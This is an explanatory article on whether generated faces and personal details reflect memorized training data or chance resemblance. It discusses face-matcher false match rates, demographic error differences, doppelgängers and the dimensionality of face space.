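# Telling memorized people from chance lookalikes in generative models

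## What separates a memorized person from a chance lookalike?

A generative model trains on a large collection of images or text and then produces new examples of the same kind. Some of its output matches a real person, such as a recognizable face, a working phone number, or an email address that belongs to someone. The output can look the same whether the model reproduced that person from its training data or produced the match without that person's data, by chance or by an informed guess.

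Suchow and Gürkan (2023), in *Coincidental Generation*, ran 1,000 computer-generated portraits through Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that can identify celebrities' faces, and it matched 144 of them to a famous person. They then submitted a real photograph of each named celebrity, and in 15% of the pairs the service was more confident about the synthetic portrait than about the photograph. They count all 144 matches as false alarms because the portraits depict nobody real. That may well be right for most of them, but they report no comparison between the named celebrities and the generator's training images. Without one, a portrait matched to an actor could be a chance lookalike or the actor's own face, reproduced from training photographs. Other researchers have leaned towards the second explanation for such matches. MIT Technology Review's *AI fake-face generators can be rewound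 to reveal the real faces* (2021) covered work by Ryan Webster and colleagues, who showed that many generated faces strikingly resemble people in the training data.

### From training pictures to a similarity score

Diffusion models, the type of image generator behind Stable Diffusion, train on a task that sounds unrelated to faces. As Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, explain it, training takes an image x, picks a noise level t, and mixes the image with random noise ε:

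x′ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here aₜ falls from 1 (a clean image) to 0 (pure noise). A neural network is trained to predict ε from x′ and t, minimizing the squared error averaged over all the training images. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove the noise a little at a time. A text prompt can steer the process.

This procedure neither requires the network to store pictures nor discourages it. A network that has in effect stored a photograph can predict the noise on that photograph very well, and the error measure does not distinguish this from a general grasp of how faces look. Whether the network stores photographs or learns how faces look in general depends a good deal on the data. According to *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024), models trained on varied images of many people often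 produce average or indistinct faces, while a model trained on enough images of one person can place that person in new settings and styles.

To compare a generated face with a real one, researchers use a face matcher, which is software that scores how likely two face images are to show the same person. The matcher turns each face into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that photographs of the same person have similar embeddings. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and typically near 0 for unrelated faces. The software declares a match when the score is above a chosen threshold. *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold for one matcher, EdgeFace, at 0.2316, where it wrongly accepts one in a thousand pairs of different people.

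The score depends on the two images and the matcher. The generator's training set does not enter into the calculation at all, so a chance lookalike and a reproduced person can get the same number. This is no mere theoretical worry. Borsukiewicz and colleagues found plenty of above-threshold matches between synthetic faces and collections of real faces that had played no part in making them, and they named the effect "phantom leakage". (Identity leakage is the face researchers' term for generated faces that carry the identity of people in the training data.)

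### Memorization as a claim about cause

Since resemblance cannot settle the matter, the definition has to refer to cause. A model has memorized a person if it outputs that person's face or details because their data was in its training set. Put as a comparison, with D for the training set and D₋ₚ for the same set without anything of person p:

P(output matches p, training on D) > P(output matches p, training on D₋ₚ)

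The gap between the two probabilities can be large or small, so memorization comes in degrees. If a text model gives someone's phone number in one answer out of ten, but would give it in one out of a billion had it trained without that person's records, it has clearly memorized the number. If the rate would be one in ten either way, the person's data made no difference, even if the number is correct. Developers can rarely afford to retrain a large model to find out, so researchers have to estimate the probability without the person's records.

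Much of the literature defines memorization without the comparison. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (Neel and Chang, 2023) sorts the definitions for text models into eidetic memorization, exposure and counterfactual memorization. Eidetic definitions build on "extractability", where a string is extractable if some prompt makes it the model's most probable continuation. For example, the address alice@wonderland.com is extractable if it is the most probable continuation of "Their email address is...". A string that anybody could have guessed passes this test as easily as a secret one. Neel and Chang note that the usual extraction test takes no account of how common the extracted text is. Counterfactual definitions come closest to the one above, because they are based on the difference the training example made.

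Suchow and Gürkan set four conditions for a chance lookalike. The output must be *generated*, not selected from existing pictures or made by altering one. It must be *confusable*, similar enough to a real person that people are likely to mistake it for them. The person must be *out-of-sample*, with no representation in the training data. The resemblance must be *coincidental*, in the narrow sense that it is an unintended side effect of how the system works. Confusability here concerns human viewers. Suchow and Gürkan warn against treating the space in which people perceive faces as interchangeable with a model's internal one, so a face matcher's score is at best a proxy for confusability.

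The out-of-sample condition is stricter than the causal definition requires. A training set of millions of photographs may include one of a woman, and the model may still produce a face like hers for reasons unrelated to that photograph. The resemblance is coincidental on the causal definition, because her data did not cause it, but Suchow and Gürkan would not call it coincidental generation. Finding a person in the training set therefore shows that memorization is possible but does not prove it. A generated face can also be a memorized copy of one man and a chance resemblance to a relative or lookalike whose pictures the developers never collected.

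### Guesses, borrowed faces and blends

Many real cases fall between recall and pure luck, and email addresses are the clearest example. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested multilingual text models by asking for the addresses of named people. The models were seldom right, and roughly 80% of the correct addresses were at Gmail, typically with the person's name before the @. The name in the prompt is a cue, a part of the prompt from which the answer can follow without memorization. The model only needs to have learned from other people's addresses to join first name to last name. Strong cues also led to correct answers about people outside the training data, as expected if the models were guessing. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and memorization tends to grow with scale, so the low rates may not hold for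 today's much bigger systems, but cues can still lead those systems to correct answers without memorization.

An output can also combine information from the prompt with memorized information. If a model is given a common name and completes the email address with the domain of an obscure dental practice, it has probably memorized something, even though it could derive the part before the @ sign from the name. If it completes the address with a common mail provider, it has guessed.

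In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) prompted image models with celebrities' names and with slightly altered versions of them. "Jodie Foster" produced the actress, while "Jolie Fuster" produced a plausible woman based on the name's demographic associations, which they call identity fabrication. For the name Casey Wilson, two models of the Stable Diffusion XL family produced faces with similarity scores above 0.37 to her real photograph, while two Flux models produced generic faces that scored below 0.07. A fabricated face can still resemble a real person with that name, because the name suggests a likely sex, ethnic background and perhaps age, and someone who has it may fit. The resemblance is better than a random guess would give, but the model would have produced the same face without any picture of that person in its training data.

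Sometimes a model produces a real person's face because a user supplied pictures of that person. Bariach and colleagues describe techniques with which users add a person to an existing image model. DreamBooth and LoRA adapt the model to a handful of uploaded pictures, and IP-Adapter transfers a face from one photograph to another. The resulting likeness is not a coincidence, but it is also not evidence that the original developer's training set contained the person. A user who adapts a model with DreamBooth does, however, train it on that person's pictures.

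The signal that steers a generator can do the same without any user's involvement. Makers of synthetic face collections often tell the generator which identity to draw by feeding it an embedding from a separate face-recognition network, which was also trained on real people. Borsukiewicz and colleagues therefore distinguish "training-data leakage" from "identity-space leakage". Their strongest case was CemiFace, a synthetic collection whose generator was trained on CASIA-WebFace, a set of 494,000 photographs. Its faces came closest to people in a larger set, WebFace4M, which had shaped the identity signal. Five of the 55 images for each supposedly synthetic person were copies of real photographs from WebFace4M, which an auditor who checked only the generator's own training data would have missed.

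A synthetic face may also draw on several people at once. When Borsukiewicz and colleagues listed the ten real images closest to each synthetic face, they most often found six to eight different people among them. In most of the collections, a single person dominated the list for fewer than 5% of the synthetic images. They conclude that most synthetic faces draw on several identities. That is plausible, though closeness in embedding space is weak evidence that one face derives from another, since a face that resembled nobody in particular would also have a mixed set of neighbours. If the conclusion holds, removing any one contributor would barely change the output, so nobody would count as memorized under the causal definition, even though each contributed something.

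### A photograph or a person

Two examples from Nasr and colleagues show how much the answer depends on what the model is supposed to have memorized. Prompted with "Ann Graham Lotz", Stable Diffusion reproduced her Wikipedia profile picture almost exactly. The researchers measure the distance between two images as the root of the average squared difference between their pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, and these two were 0.031 apart. Prompted for a photograph of Barack Obama, the same model produced a clearly recognizable picture of him, but the four nearest training images were each more than 0.3 away. The researchers count only the Lotz image as memorized.

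The Lotz picture is a near copy of a particular training image, including its background. The Obama picture shows that the model has learned an identity from many photographs and can render it in a pose that none of them contains. Both are memorization of a person in the causal sense, since it is hard to see how a model trained without any pictures of Obama could draw him on request. Nasr and colleagues call their definition intentionally conservative and say that new, recognizable pictures of someone could still harm that person's privacy. The pixel measure detects copying, while a face matcher is better for recognizing identity.

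The two also need different thought experiments. To test whether the Lotz photograph caused the near copy, one would remove that photograph and its duplicates. To test a likeness of Obama, one would have to remove every image that shows him, including those whose captions don't name him. Removing a single photograph would change almost nothing, because the model could still learn his face from the others.

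### What depends on the cause

Developers can reduce memorization by removing duplicates from the training data, since repeated images are orders of magnitude more likely to be memorized than unrepeated ones, as Nasr and colleagues note. European data protection law also gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data. Neel and Chang explain that deleting a row from a database is fairly simple, but removing its influence from a trained model is an open research problem. Reducing memorization may also lower accuracy. Neel and Chang cite a theoretical result by Vitaly Feldman that a model must memorize some labels to predict well when its data contains many rare subgroups.

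None of this helps with a chance lookalike. A model that resembles someone by luck or by a good guess contains nothing of theirs to delete, and retraining it without their data would give the same output at the same rate. Suchow and Gürkan point out that differential privacy, the strongest formal guarantee for people in a training set, does not protect people outside it. Outputs could instead be checked against a register of faces, much as logo designers search trademark registers, but Suchow and Gürkan consider a register of all faces impractical, and unethical because it would be a database of everyone's identity. PimEyes, a face search engine with more than 900 million images, is a partial version. In *Synthetic Data and Reverse Image Search*, Ridgway and Malevé (2024) submitted faces from the website thispersondoesnotexist.com to PimEyes. It returned similar faces, but they often could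 not tell whether those faces were themselves real or synthetic.

A chance lookalike may harm a person as much as a memorized image does. Bariach and colleagues, after reviewing court cases on the use of people's images, define a likeness by whether viewers are likely to be unsure if it shows the person, and most of the harms they list, such as damage to reputation, come from the image being circulated. The cause matters more once someone is held responsible for the image. The OECD's *AI-Generated Model Image Sparks Portrait Rights Controversy in Taiwan* (2026) reports that the fashion brand Life8 apologized and withdrew advertising images after a male model complained that they reproduced him, including his tattoos and the shape of his eyes. Matching tattoos are hard to attribute to chance, but they are as consistent with an uploaded photograph as with a memorized one.

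The evidence is more evenly balanced in the Scottish case of Briony Monroe, who believes that Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress", has her face. In the STV News article *"I believe my face was used to create an AI actress"*, Particle 6, the company behind the character, said that the likeness is purely coincidental and that it used none of her data. If Particle 6 used another company's image model, it may be unable to tell whether her pictures were in the training set, because the makers of leading image models do not fully disclose their data.

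A company that gathers its own training data can say more. In *What if real people recognize themselves in your photo?*, a help page from a company that sells generated faces, Elena puts the chance that the company generated a complaining stranger's face at 0%, because its system trained only on in-house shoots with professional models. If this is accurate, the only people the system could have memorized are the models who posed, though it could still produce a stranger's double by chance.

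## How often does face recognition match two different people?

Two photographs of one person never produce quite the same embedding, because the light, the angle and the person's age differ. Photographs of different people sometimes produce similar embeddings. The similarity scores for same-person and different-person pairs overlap, so a face matcher makes some mistakes at any threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches between different people but increases missed matches, where the matcher fails to recognize one person in two photographs.

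The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people that the matcher wrongly accepts at a given threshold. The best-known public tests come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that testers run the matcher on pairs of photographs of different people, then divide the number of scores at or above the threshold by the number of pairs. The two people in a pair should have the same sex and a similar age and ethnicity, because almost any matcher would have a low FMR if young women were paired with old men.

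A threshold applies only to the matcher it was set for. Some developers score from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100 or from 300 to 10,000, and a new version of the same product may need a new threshold. NIST warns that the scores are not probabilities, so a score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that two pictures show the same person.

With good photographs, face recognition misses few genuine matches even at a strict threshold. Rathgeb, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Detection of Doppelgängers based on Deep Face Representations*, tested a commercial matcher on 6,375 same-person pairs and about 3.7 million pairs of strangers. It missed none of the same-person pairs at an FMR of 1%, and 0.17% of them at an FMR of 0.01%. The leading algorithms have improved quickly. According to Grother, Ngan and Watson, in *State of the Art in Biometrics*, the miss rate of one American developer's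 software at an FMR of one in a million fell from 28% to under 0.2% between 2017 and 2023.

### From one comparison to a search

Checking whether a generated face belongs to a person in the training data requires comparing it with the whole training set. In this one-to-many search, each comparison could match two different people by chance.

The probability that one comparison with a stranger does *not* produce a match is 1 − FMR. If a search makes N comparisons and they are independent, the probability that none of them produces a match is (1 − FMR) multiplied by itself N times. The probability of at least one false match is what remains:

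P(at least one false match) = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

NIST's 2022 technical note *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* calls this quantity the false positive identification rate. This rate is approximately N × FMR when FMR is much smaller than 1/N. The table gives the probability for three collection sizes, with the average number of false matches per search in brackets.

| Faces searched (N) | FMR of 1 in 1,000 | FMR of 1 in 1,000,000 |
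|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.995% (10) | 1.0% (0.01) |
| 70,000 | over 99.999% (70) | 6.8% (0.07) |
| 4 million | over 99.999% (4,000) | 98.2% (4) |

The middle row is the size of Flickr-Faces-HQ, a common training set for face generators, and the last is roughly the size of WebFace4M. Borsukiewicz and colleagues set their EdgeFace threshold at an FMR of one in a thousand, which produces at least one false match in almost every search of 10,000 strangers. An auditor who counted any match at that threshold as memorization would flag nearly every synthetic face, regardless of whose faces the generator was trained on.

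The number of chance matches also grows with the number of generated faces. If an auditor searches 10,000 generated faces against 70,000 training photographs at an FMR of one in a million, about 680 of the faces should match at least one photograph by chance alone. The auditor could easily pick the most striking of these matches for a figure in a paper, but they would be very weak evidence of memorization.

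To keep the chance of a false match below 1% in a search of 4 million faces, the FMR must be no more than about 1 in 400 million. This is demanding but plausible. In the presentation by Grother, Ngan and Watson, the same developer's search software missed under 0.3% of the people it should have found in a gallery of 1.6 million, while raising a false alarm in 1% of searches for people who were not in the gallery. If the formula applies to that software, its FMR was about 1 in 160 million. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) lists several companies with miss rates of 0.10% to 0.15% at one false alarm per thousand searches. These results come from photographs of real people, many of them taken for official purposes, and may not carry over to generated faces.

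Many searches use no threshold. Police software often returns a fixed number of the most similar faces for a human to review. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, point out that the false positive rate of such a system is 100%, since it returns candidates even when the person is not in the database. A study that shows each generated face beside its nearest neighbour in the training data has the same problem, because every face has a nearest neighbour. The pairing is informative only if the similarity score is unusually high.

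### Why the comparisons are not independent

The average number of false matches in a search is N × FMR whether or not the comparisons are independent, provided that FMR is the average over the pairs actually compared. Dependence changes how the matches are spread across searches. Suppose each search covers 1,000 faces and the average FMR is 1 in 1,000. If every face searched for carries the same risk, about 63% of searches return at least one false match. If a tenth of the faces searched for are ordinary-looking enough to have an FMR of 1 in 100, and the rest never match anyone, only about 10% of searches return a false match, but those return ten on average. So a formula that assumes equal risk tends to overstate how many generated faces will match somebody and understate how many strangers each of those faces will match.

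Face collections also contain several pictures of each person. If a generated face resembles one photograph of a woman, it probably resembles her other photographs too, so twenty pictures of her do not give twenty independent chances of a false match.

An early experiment shows how much results can differ from what a single formula predicts. *Benchmarking Human Face Similarity Using Identical Twins* (Sami, Soleymani and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2005 study in which Kosmerlj and colleagues counted how many people in each of two datasets had at least one false match. At a false accept rate of 0.1%, 92% of the people in one dataset had a false match, compared with almost nobody in the other. Kosmerlj and colleagues thought that their software's weakness might have exaggerated the number of lookalikes.

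NIST's note deals with the largest known source of variation, which is that the FMR depends on who the two people are. It replaces the single rate with a table of rates, FMRᵢⱼ, for a person from group i compared with a person from group j. If the collection has nⱼ people from group j, the probability of a false match for someone from group i becomes:

P(at least one false match) = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − FMRᵢⱼ)ⁿʲ

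Here ∏ⱼ means the product of the terms for all the groups. If all the rates are equal, this reduces to the original formula. NIST notes that researchers widely believe rates are equal for fingerprints and irises. If false matches instead occur only within a group, your risk depends on how many people from your group are in the collection, not on its total size.

Faces are much closer to the second extreme. In *Face Recognition*, a set of workshop slides from June 2026, NIST scientist Patrick Grother presents false match rates for men aged 20 to 35 from 22 countries, all from one algorithm at one threshold (Grother, 2026). The nominal rate was 3 in 100,000. The rate was about 1 in 24,000 for two men from Eastern Europe and about 1 in 1,550 for two men from West Africa. When one man came from Poland and the other from Ghana, it was no more than about 1 in a million.

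In a search of 10,000 faces, the nominal rate predicts at least one false match 26% of the time. For the same software at the same setting, the group rates predict one 34% of the time for an Eastern European man searched against 10,000 other Eastern Europeans, and more than 99% of the time for a West African man searched against 10,000 other West Africans. If the West African man were searched against 10,000 Poles instead, the figure would be about 1%.

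The formula also fails for a significant minority of search algorithms, because they do not run N separate comparisons. NIST reports that some of them adjust the scores so that the false alarm rate stays constant as the collection grows. Testers cannot calculate the false alarm rate of such a system from one-to-one tests, so they have to run searches. But a researcher who computes the cosine between a generated face and every training image is making N comparisons, so the version of the formula with groups applies.

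### Who gets mistaken for whom

NIST first documented these differences at scale in 2019. Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were US mugshots, visa photos, photos from applications for immigration benefits, and photos taken at border crossings. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Rates of missed matches usually differed by less than a factor of 3.

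On the application photographs, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China reversed the pattern for East Asian faces, which suggests that the faces used to train a matcher strongly influence these differences. Women had more false positives than men, and children and old people had more than the middle-aged. The differences also appear in high-quality pictures, so poor photography cannot be the main explanation.

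Large differences in false positive rates between groups have persisted since the 2019 algorithms. NIST's 2025 guide describes a test with a gallery of 727,975 border photographs of about 350,000 people of both sexes from four regions of birth. One algorithm's false positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. Another algorithm kept every group's rate within three times the rate for European women, so differences this large are avoidable.

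According to the guide, the factor of 200 reflects both how well the algorithm tells East Asian women apart and how many of them are in the gallery, since a larger group creates more chances for a false match. The gallery contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If nearly all false matches stay within a group and everyone has about the same number of photographs, dividing by group size leaves East Asian women with about 60 times the Eastern European rate per comparison, and West African women with about 50 times. The correction removes most of the large difference between East Asian and West African women in the raw results.

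One search algorithm in Grother's 2026 slides raised a false alarm in 1 of every 16 searches for East Asian women. Liguori's notes on the talk, *Session 1 — Benchmarking and Evaluation* (2026), give error rates ranging from roughly 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 72 across groups. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, as of March 2026, that followed a mistaken match.

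Generated faces therefore can't all be judged by one match threshold. Even if a generator memorized nobody, a matcher like the ones above would find far more false matches for the East Asian women it generates than for the European men. An auditor might conclude that the generator leaks the identities of some groups more than others, when the matcher is worse at telling people in those groups apart.

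Image quality also affects the false match rate (FMR). In Grother's slides, comparing a 32 by 24 pixel face with a somewhat larger one gave two different people a high similarity score, and turning the head raised both false matches and missed matches. An FMR measured on passport-style portraits will therefore underestimate the rate for a small face in the background of a generated street scene.

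### Twins and doppelgängers

Identical twins are the hardest case. *Distinguishing Identical Twins by Face Recognition*, an early NIST-led study by Phillips, Flynn and colleagues, used photographs of 126 pairs. As Sami and colleagues summarize it, commercial matchers could tell the twins apart under studio lighting with neutral expressions, but did measurably worse when the lighting or expression varied.

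Newer software still mistakes close relatives for the same person. Slides that NIST presented in 2025 show two leading algorithms, from the companies Idemia and Paravision, each accepting a pair of twins as one person, and also a NIST employee and her sister. One pair scored only about half as high as the other but still passed. Strangers reach such scores less than once in two million comparisons, so even a very strict threshold does not keep relatives apart. In another demonstration, Grother, Ngan and Watson put the employee's picture among 12 million mugshots and searched for her sister. Ten algorithms returned the employee first, although with weak scores.

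Better face recognition software may increase false matches. Developers train matchers to ignore changes in age, hair and lighting, and Rathgeb and colleagues suggest this tolerance may make a matcher more likely to accept an impostor.

In the United States, twins and other multiples made up about 3.2% of live births in 2022, and Grother puts the share of the population with an identical twin at 0.7%. At that rate, about 490 people in a collection of 70,000 Americans would have an identical twin, and that twin might well not be in the collection.

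Rathgeb and colleagues studied doppelgängers, unrelated people who look alike. They searched the web for terms such as "lookalikes", checked the results by hand, and collected 400 pairs of mostly frontal pictures, half male and half female. Many of the pictures show celebrities. They ran 389 of these pairs through the commercial matcher, along with 4,305 pairs from an older collection of people who resemble or imitate one another, for comparison.

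| FMR for random strangers | Doppelgänger pairs accepted | Pairs accepted in the older collection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 52.4% | 39.7% |
| 0.1% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| 0.01% | 17.2% | 6.9% |

Tightening the threshold enough to make random strangers match a hundred times less often only reduces the match rate between doppelgängers to a third of what it was. At the strictest setting, a doppelgänger pair is about 1,700 times as likely to match as a random pair. A low FMR is therefore a poor guide to how a matcher will perform on the people who look most alike, who are also the ones who rank highest in a large search.

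Rathgeb and colleagues deliberately searched for lookalikes, so the 17% is the chance that a known lookalike passes as the same person. It does not measure how many people have a lookalike, which depends on the size and make-up of the population.

They also built a detector to try to improve on the plain distance between embeddings. It subtracts one embedding from the other, element by element, and a classifier decides from the differences whether the pictures show one person or two similar ones. They had too few real doppelgängers to train it on, so they made artificial ones by blending pairs of faces. At the setting where both kinds of error are equally common, the detector was wrong about 2.6% to 2.8% of the time, a modest improvement on the 3.7% for plain distance. At that setting, accepting only about 3% of doppelgängers as matches also means rejecting about 3% of genuine pairs.

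### Where people and matchers disagree

People and face matchers mostly agree about two pictures of one person, at least when the pictures are good, but they agree much less about which different people look alike. Each pair in the doppelgänger collection looked similar enough for somebody to call the two people lookalikes and for the researchers to keep it. On the matcher's scale from 0 to 1, pictures of the same person scored 0.92 on average, with little variation, and random strangers scored 0.05. The doppelgängers averaged 0.34 but ranged from 0.01 to 0.96. Some pairs that people had picked out as strikingly similar therefore scored as low as random strangers, while others scored as high as two pictures of the same person.

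Rathgeb and colleagues note that a matcher may also give a high score to two faces that look quite different to a person. They mention "master faces", which researchers construct to match many people at once. A generated face that scores high against a real photograph may therefore look nothing like the person photographed.

Sami and colleagues trained a neural network on one of the largest collections of twin photographs to measure how similar two faces are, regardless of whose they are. It reached an AUC of 0.98 on its test task, meaning it would rank a random pair of the kind it was meant to find above a random other pair about 98% of the time. They then compared its similarity scores with those of a face matcher and concluded that perceived similarity contributes to a matcher's score but may not be the main factor. They also cite a 2018 study by Sadovnik and colleagues, who retrained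 a face-recognition network on faces that people had judged similar. The network became worse at recognizing individuals, as one would expect if recognizing a person and judging a resemblance are different tasks.

Software is still far better than people at recognizing unfamiliar faces, according to Grother's summary, especially when the viewers are untrained or tired, or when the gallery is large, because one person can remember only about 5,000 faces. Rathgeb and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which 50 people judged pairs of lookalikes and did little better than guessing, except when they knew the faces. A stranger is therefore a poor judge of whether a generated face is that of the woman in a training photograph, and her sister is a much better one.

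But according to Grother, people do better than automated matchers with faces they know well, and when they can rule out a match by finding a small feature that appears in only one of the pictures. With clear enough pictures, people also do better on twins and siblings. Rathgeb and colleagues suggest that a human examiner could separate doppelgängers by ear shape and facial marks, which automated matchers normally do not process.

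## Does every generated face resemble someone who exists?

A search through a large enough collection of faces will match almost any face to a stranger. Suchow and Gürkan extend this to all of humanity, arguing that every synthetic portrait captures the likeness of at least one real person, alive, dead or not yet born. If they are right, even a generator that memorized nobody would produce faces that resemble real people.

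Suchow and Gürkan's argument starts from "face space", psychologists' picture of faces as points arranged so that similar-looking faces lie close together. The number of dimensions is roughly the number of independent ways faces can look different to a viewer. They put the number at 7 to 12 for human viewers, far below the hundreds or thousands that image generators use. With billions of people in such a small space, any point in it, including a generated face, should have a real face very near it.

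### How close is the nearest face?

Suppose N faces lie evenly spread through a space whose total volume is 1. Each face then has an average volume of 1/N to itself. In D dimensions, a cube with that volume has sides of length N^(−1/D), so the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour is roughly:

r ≈ N^(−1/D)

| Dimensions (D) | 5,000 people | 70,000 people | 7.8 billion people | 200 billion people |
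|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 12 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

An average person knows about 5,000 faces, and Flickr-Faces-HQ has 70,000 photographs. Suchow and Gürkan put the number of people alive at 7.8 billion and the number who will ever live at 200 billion. They get the second figure by assuming that we live at no special point in history, so about as many people are still to come as the 100 billion who have lived so far.

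If the space is a cube, a random stranger is more than 25 times as far away as the nearest living neighbour in 7 dimensions, and about nine times as far in 12. In 100 dimensions, going from 5,000 people to 7.8 billion barely brings the nearest face closer. The exact formula has an extra factor that slightly lowers the values for 7 and 12 dimensions and multiplies those for 100 by about 2.5, but it does not change the effect of population size. Suchow and Gürkan think faces seem unique to us because we know far too few people to have met the closest lookalikes.

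The formula gives an average, but the claim is about every portrait. This difference matters little if the faces are evenly spread. In 7 dimensions, only about 1 portrait in 45,000 would then be more than one and a half times the average distance from its nearest neighbour.

### Are there more people than distinguishable faces?

Whether a distance of 0.04 is small enough to make a portrait a likeness depends on how finely viewers can tell faces apart. Suchow and Gürkan therefore multiply the distance by d′, a measure of that ability, and count the portrait as a likeness if the result falls below a threshold. They give no value for d′, and the conclusion depends heavily on it.

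Let d′ be the number of just noticeable differences (JNDs) along each side of the space, where a JND is the smallest difference a viewer can reliably detect. A space with D dimensions then holds about d′ᴰ distinguishable faces. If a likeness means a difference of less than one JND, Suchow and Gürkan's condition holds when there are more people than distinguishable faces. For the living population, d′ must be below about 26 in 7 dimensions and below 7 in 12.

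If faces varied in ten distinguishable steps along each of 7 dimensions, there would be 10 million distinguishable faces, and a generated face would have about 780 living doubles. With 12 dimensions there would be a trillion, and fewer than 1 in 100 generated faces would have a living double. The range of 7 to 12 dimensions therefore doesn't settle whether a generated face is likely to resemble someone alive.

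The range comes from two works published in 2020. *An empirical estimate of the dimensionality of face space*, which Suchow co-wrote, compared how different faces look when paired with their nearest neighbours and when paired at random. Even the nearest neighbours looked 0.76 times as different as random pairs, which gives an estimate of 7 to 12 dimensions. This estimate uses the same relationship between distance and dimension as the argument about doubles, so an error in that relationship would affect the argument twice. Near-identical doubles appear only when one extrapolates from the sample to billions of people.

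Ryali, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Leveraging Computer Vision Face Representation to Understand Human Face Representation*, asked people to rate the similarity of pairs drawn from 595 photographs. They fitted a model that predicts the ratings from features of a face's shape and texture. The model did almost as well with 8 features as with the full set, and equally well with 12. But a model that used only the four dimensions that best separate men from women and the four racial groups achieved 81% of the full performance. Sex and race don't help distinguish two women who look alike. Ryali and colleagues acknowledge that their method may play down features that distinguish individuals but add little to predicting the ratings, so the number of dimensions that matter for lookalikes could well be higher than 12.

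Real faces are also unevenly spread, with typical faces crowded near the middle of face space and distinctive ones further out. This makes doubles more likely for most generated faces, since a generator mostly produces common kinds of faces, but it weakens the claim that every generated face has a double. Clustering also undermines an argument Suchow and Gürkan give for low dimensionality, that strong resemblance would not exist in a space with many dimensions. Identical twins would look alike in a space with any number of dimensions because their shared genes put them close together.

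How many doubles a face has also depends on who is looking. In *You probably have a twin stranger* (2018), Suchow distinguishes three standards for calling two people identical. Under the strictest, nobody could ever learn to tell them apart, and even identical twins fail it. Under the second, no untrained observer could tell them apart, including the best recognizers, which he thinks is unlikely for strangers. Under the third, the average untrained person could not tell them apart, and this is the only standard by which he finds a double plausible. The 2023 claim is believable by this third standard, but someone who knows the double well may still be able to tell the generated face from the real one.

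Measurements of real faces have led others to nearly the opposite conclusion. Lucas and Henneberg (2015), in *Are human faces unique?*, took eight facial measurements from a database of 3,982 people and found that at most seven were needed to tell everyone apart. They put the chance of a duplicate on all eight at about 1 in 100 trillion. Meester, Preneel and Wenmackers, in *Reply to Lucas & Henneberg*, object that they offer no probabilistic model to support such conclusions. Even if the figure were right for any two people, about 300,000 of the roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ pairs of living people would be duplicates. Exact agreement in measurements is also a much stricter test than looking alike, since few viewers would notice that one nose is a millimetre longer. *How Unique Is a Face* (2021) describes knowledge of how distinctive faces are as incomplete, which seems fair.

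### What the celebrity test measured

Suchow and Gürkan also tested synthetic portraits with Amazon Rekognition. It matched 14% of them to a celebrity, and 15% of those scored higher than a real photograph of the same celebrity. Multiplying the two shares, they infer that 2.1% of synthetic portraits lie within one JND of a celebrity, as judged by a machine. They say Rekognition recognizes about 8 million celebrities, one ten-thousandth of the total population. The whole population should supply many more close matches.

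Eight million is about a thousandth of the 7.8 billion people alive; one ten-thousandth would be 780,000. The 8 million figure may also be wrong. When Amazon's cloud division, AWS, introduced celebrity recognition, its *Amazon Rekognition Update* gave the number as hundreds of thousands. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition improves the accuracy of celebrity recognition, adds new attributes* (2021) gave it as "tens of thousands", and the AWS documentation page *Celebrity recognition compared to face search* gives it as "well over a hundred thousand".

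If a collection of 8 million celebrities contains 0.021 close matches per portrait, and celebrities are typical of everyone else, 7.8 billion people would include about 20. If the collection held only 780,000 celebrities, the total would be about 200, which would strengthen the argument that generated faces resemble real people. The 2.1% match rate is the more serious problem for that argument.

Generators sometimes reproduce people from their training data, so a generated face that resembles a celebrity may be a memorized portrait rather than a chance lookalike. *This Person (Probably) Exists. Identity Membership Attacks Against GAN Generated Faces* (2021) shows faces from a generator trained on part of VGGFace2, a collection with several photographs of each person. Many of the faces are plainly people from the training set in new poses. Celebrities are a poor choice for testing how often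 chance lookalikes occur, because they are the people most likely to appear many times in a training collection.

The 2.1% does not measure just-noticeable differences (JNDs) either. A JND describes how reliably a viewer can tell two things apart over repeated judgments, whereas Suchow and Gürkan compared one confidence score for the portrait with one for a single photograph of the celebrity. A badly lit photograph could score lower than the portrait even if anyone could see that the faces were different.

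Suchow and Gürkan did not run photographs of ordinary people through the service to see how often it names a celebrity for them. BuzzFeed News' *We Tested The FBI's Most Wanted List On Amazon's Celebrity Recognition Tool* reports a similar test. The tool matched 17 of 507 photographs (3.4%) from the FBI's historical list to celebrities with at least 95% confidence, and it identified one suspect as the television painter Bob Ross. Suchow and Gürkan counted matches at any confidence above 50%, so their 14% may be no higher than the rate for real strangers. Amazon told BuzzFeed News that it designed the celebrity tool to return lookalikes, such as an actor in heavy make-up, and that the tool is separate from its face-recognition system.

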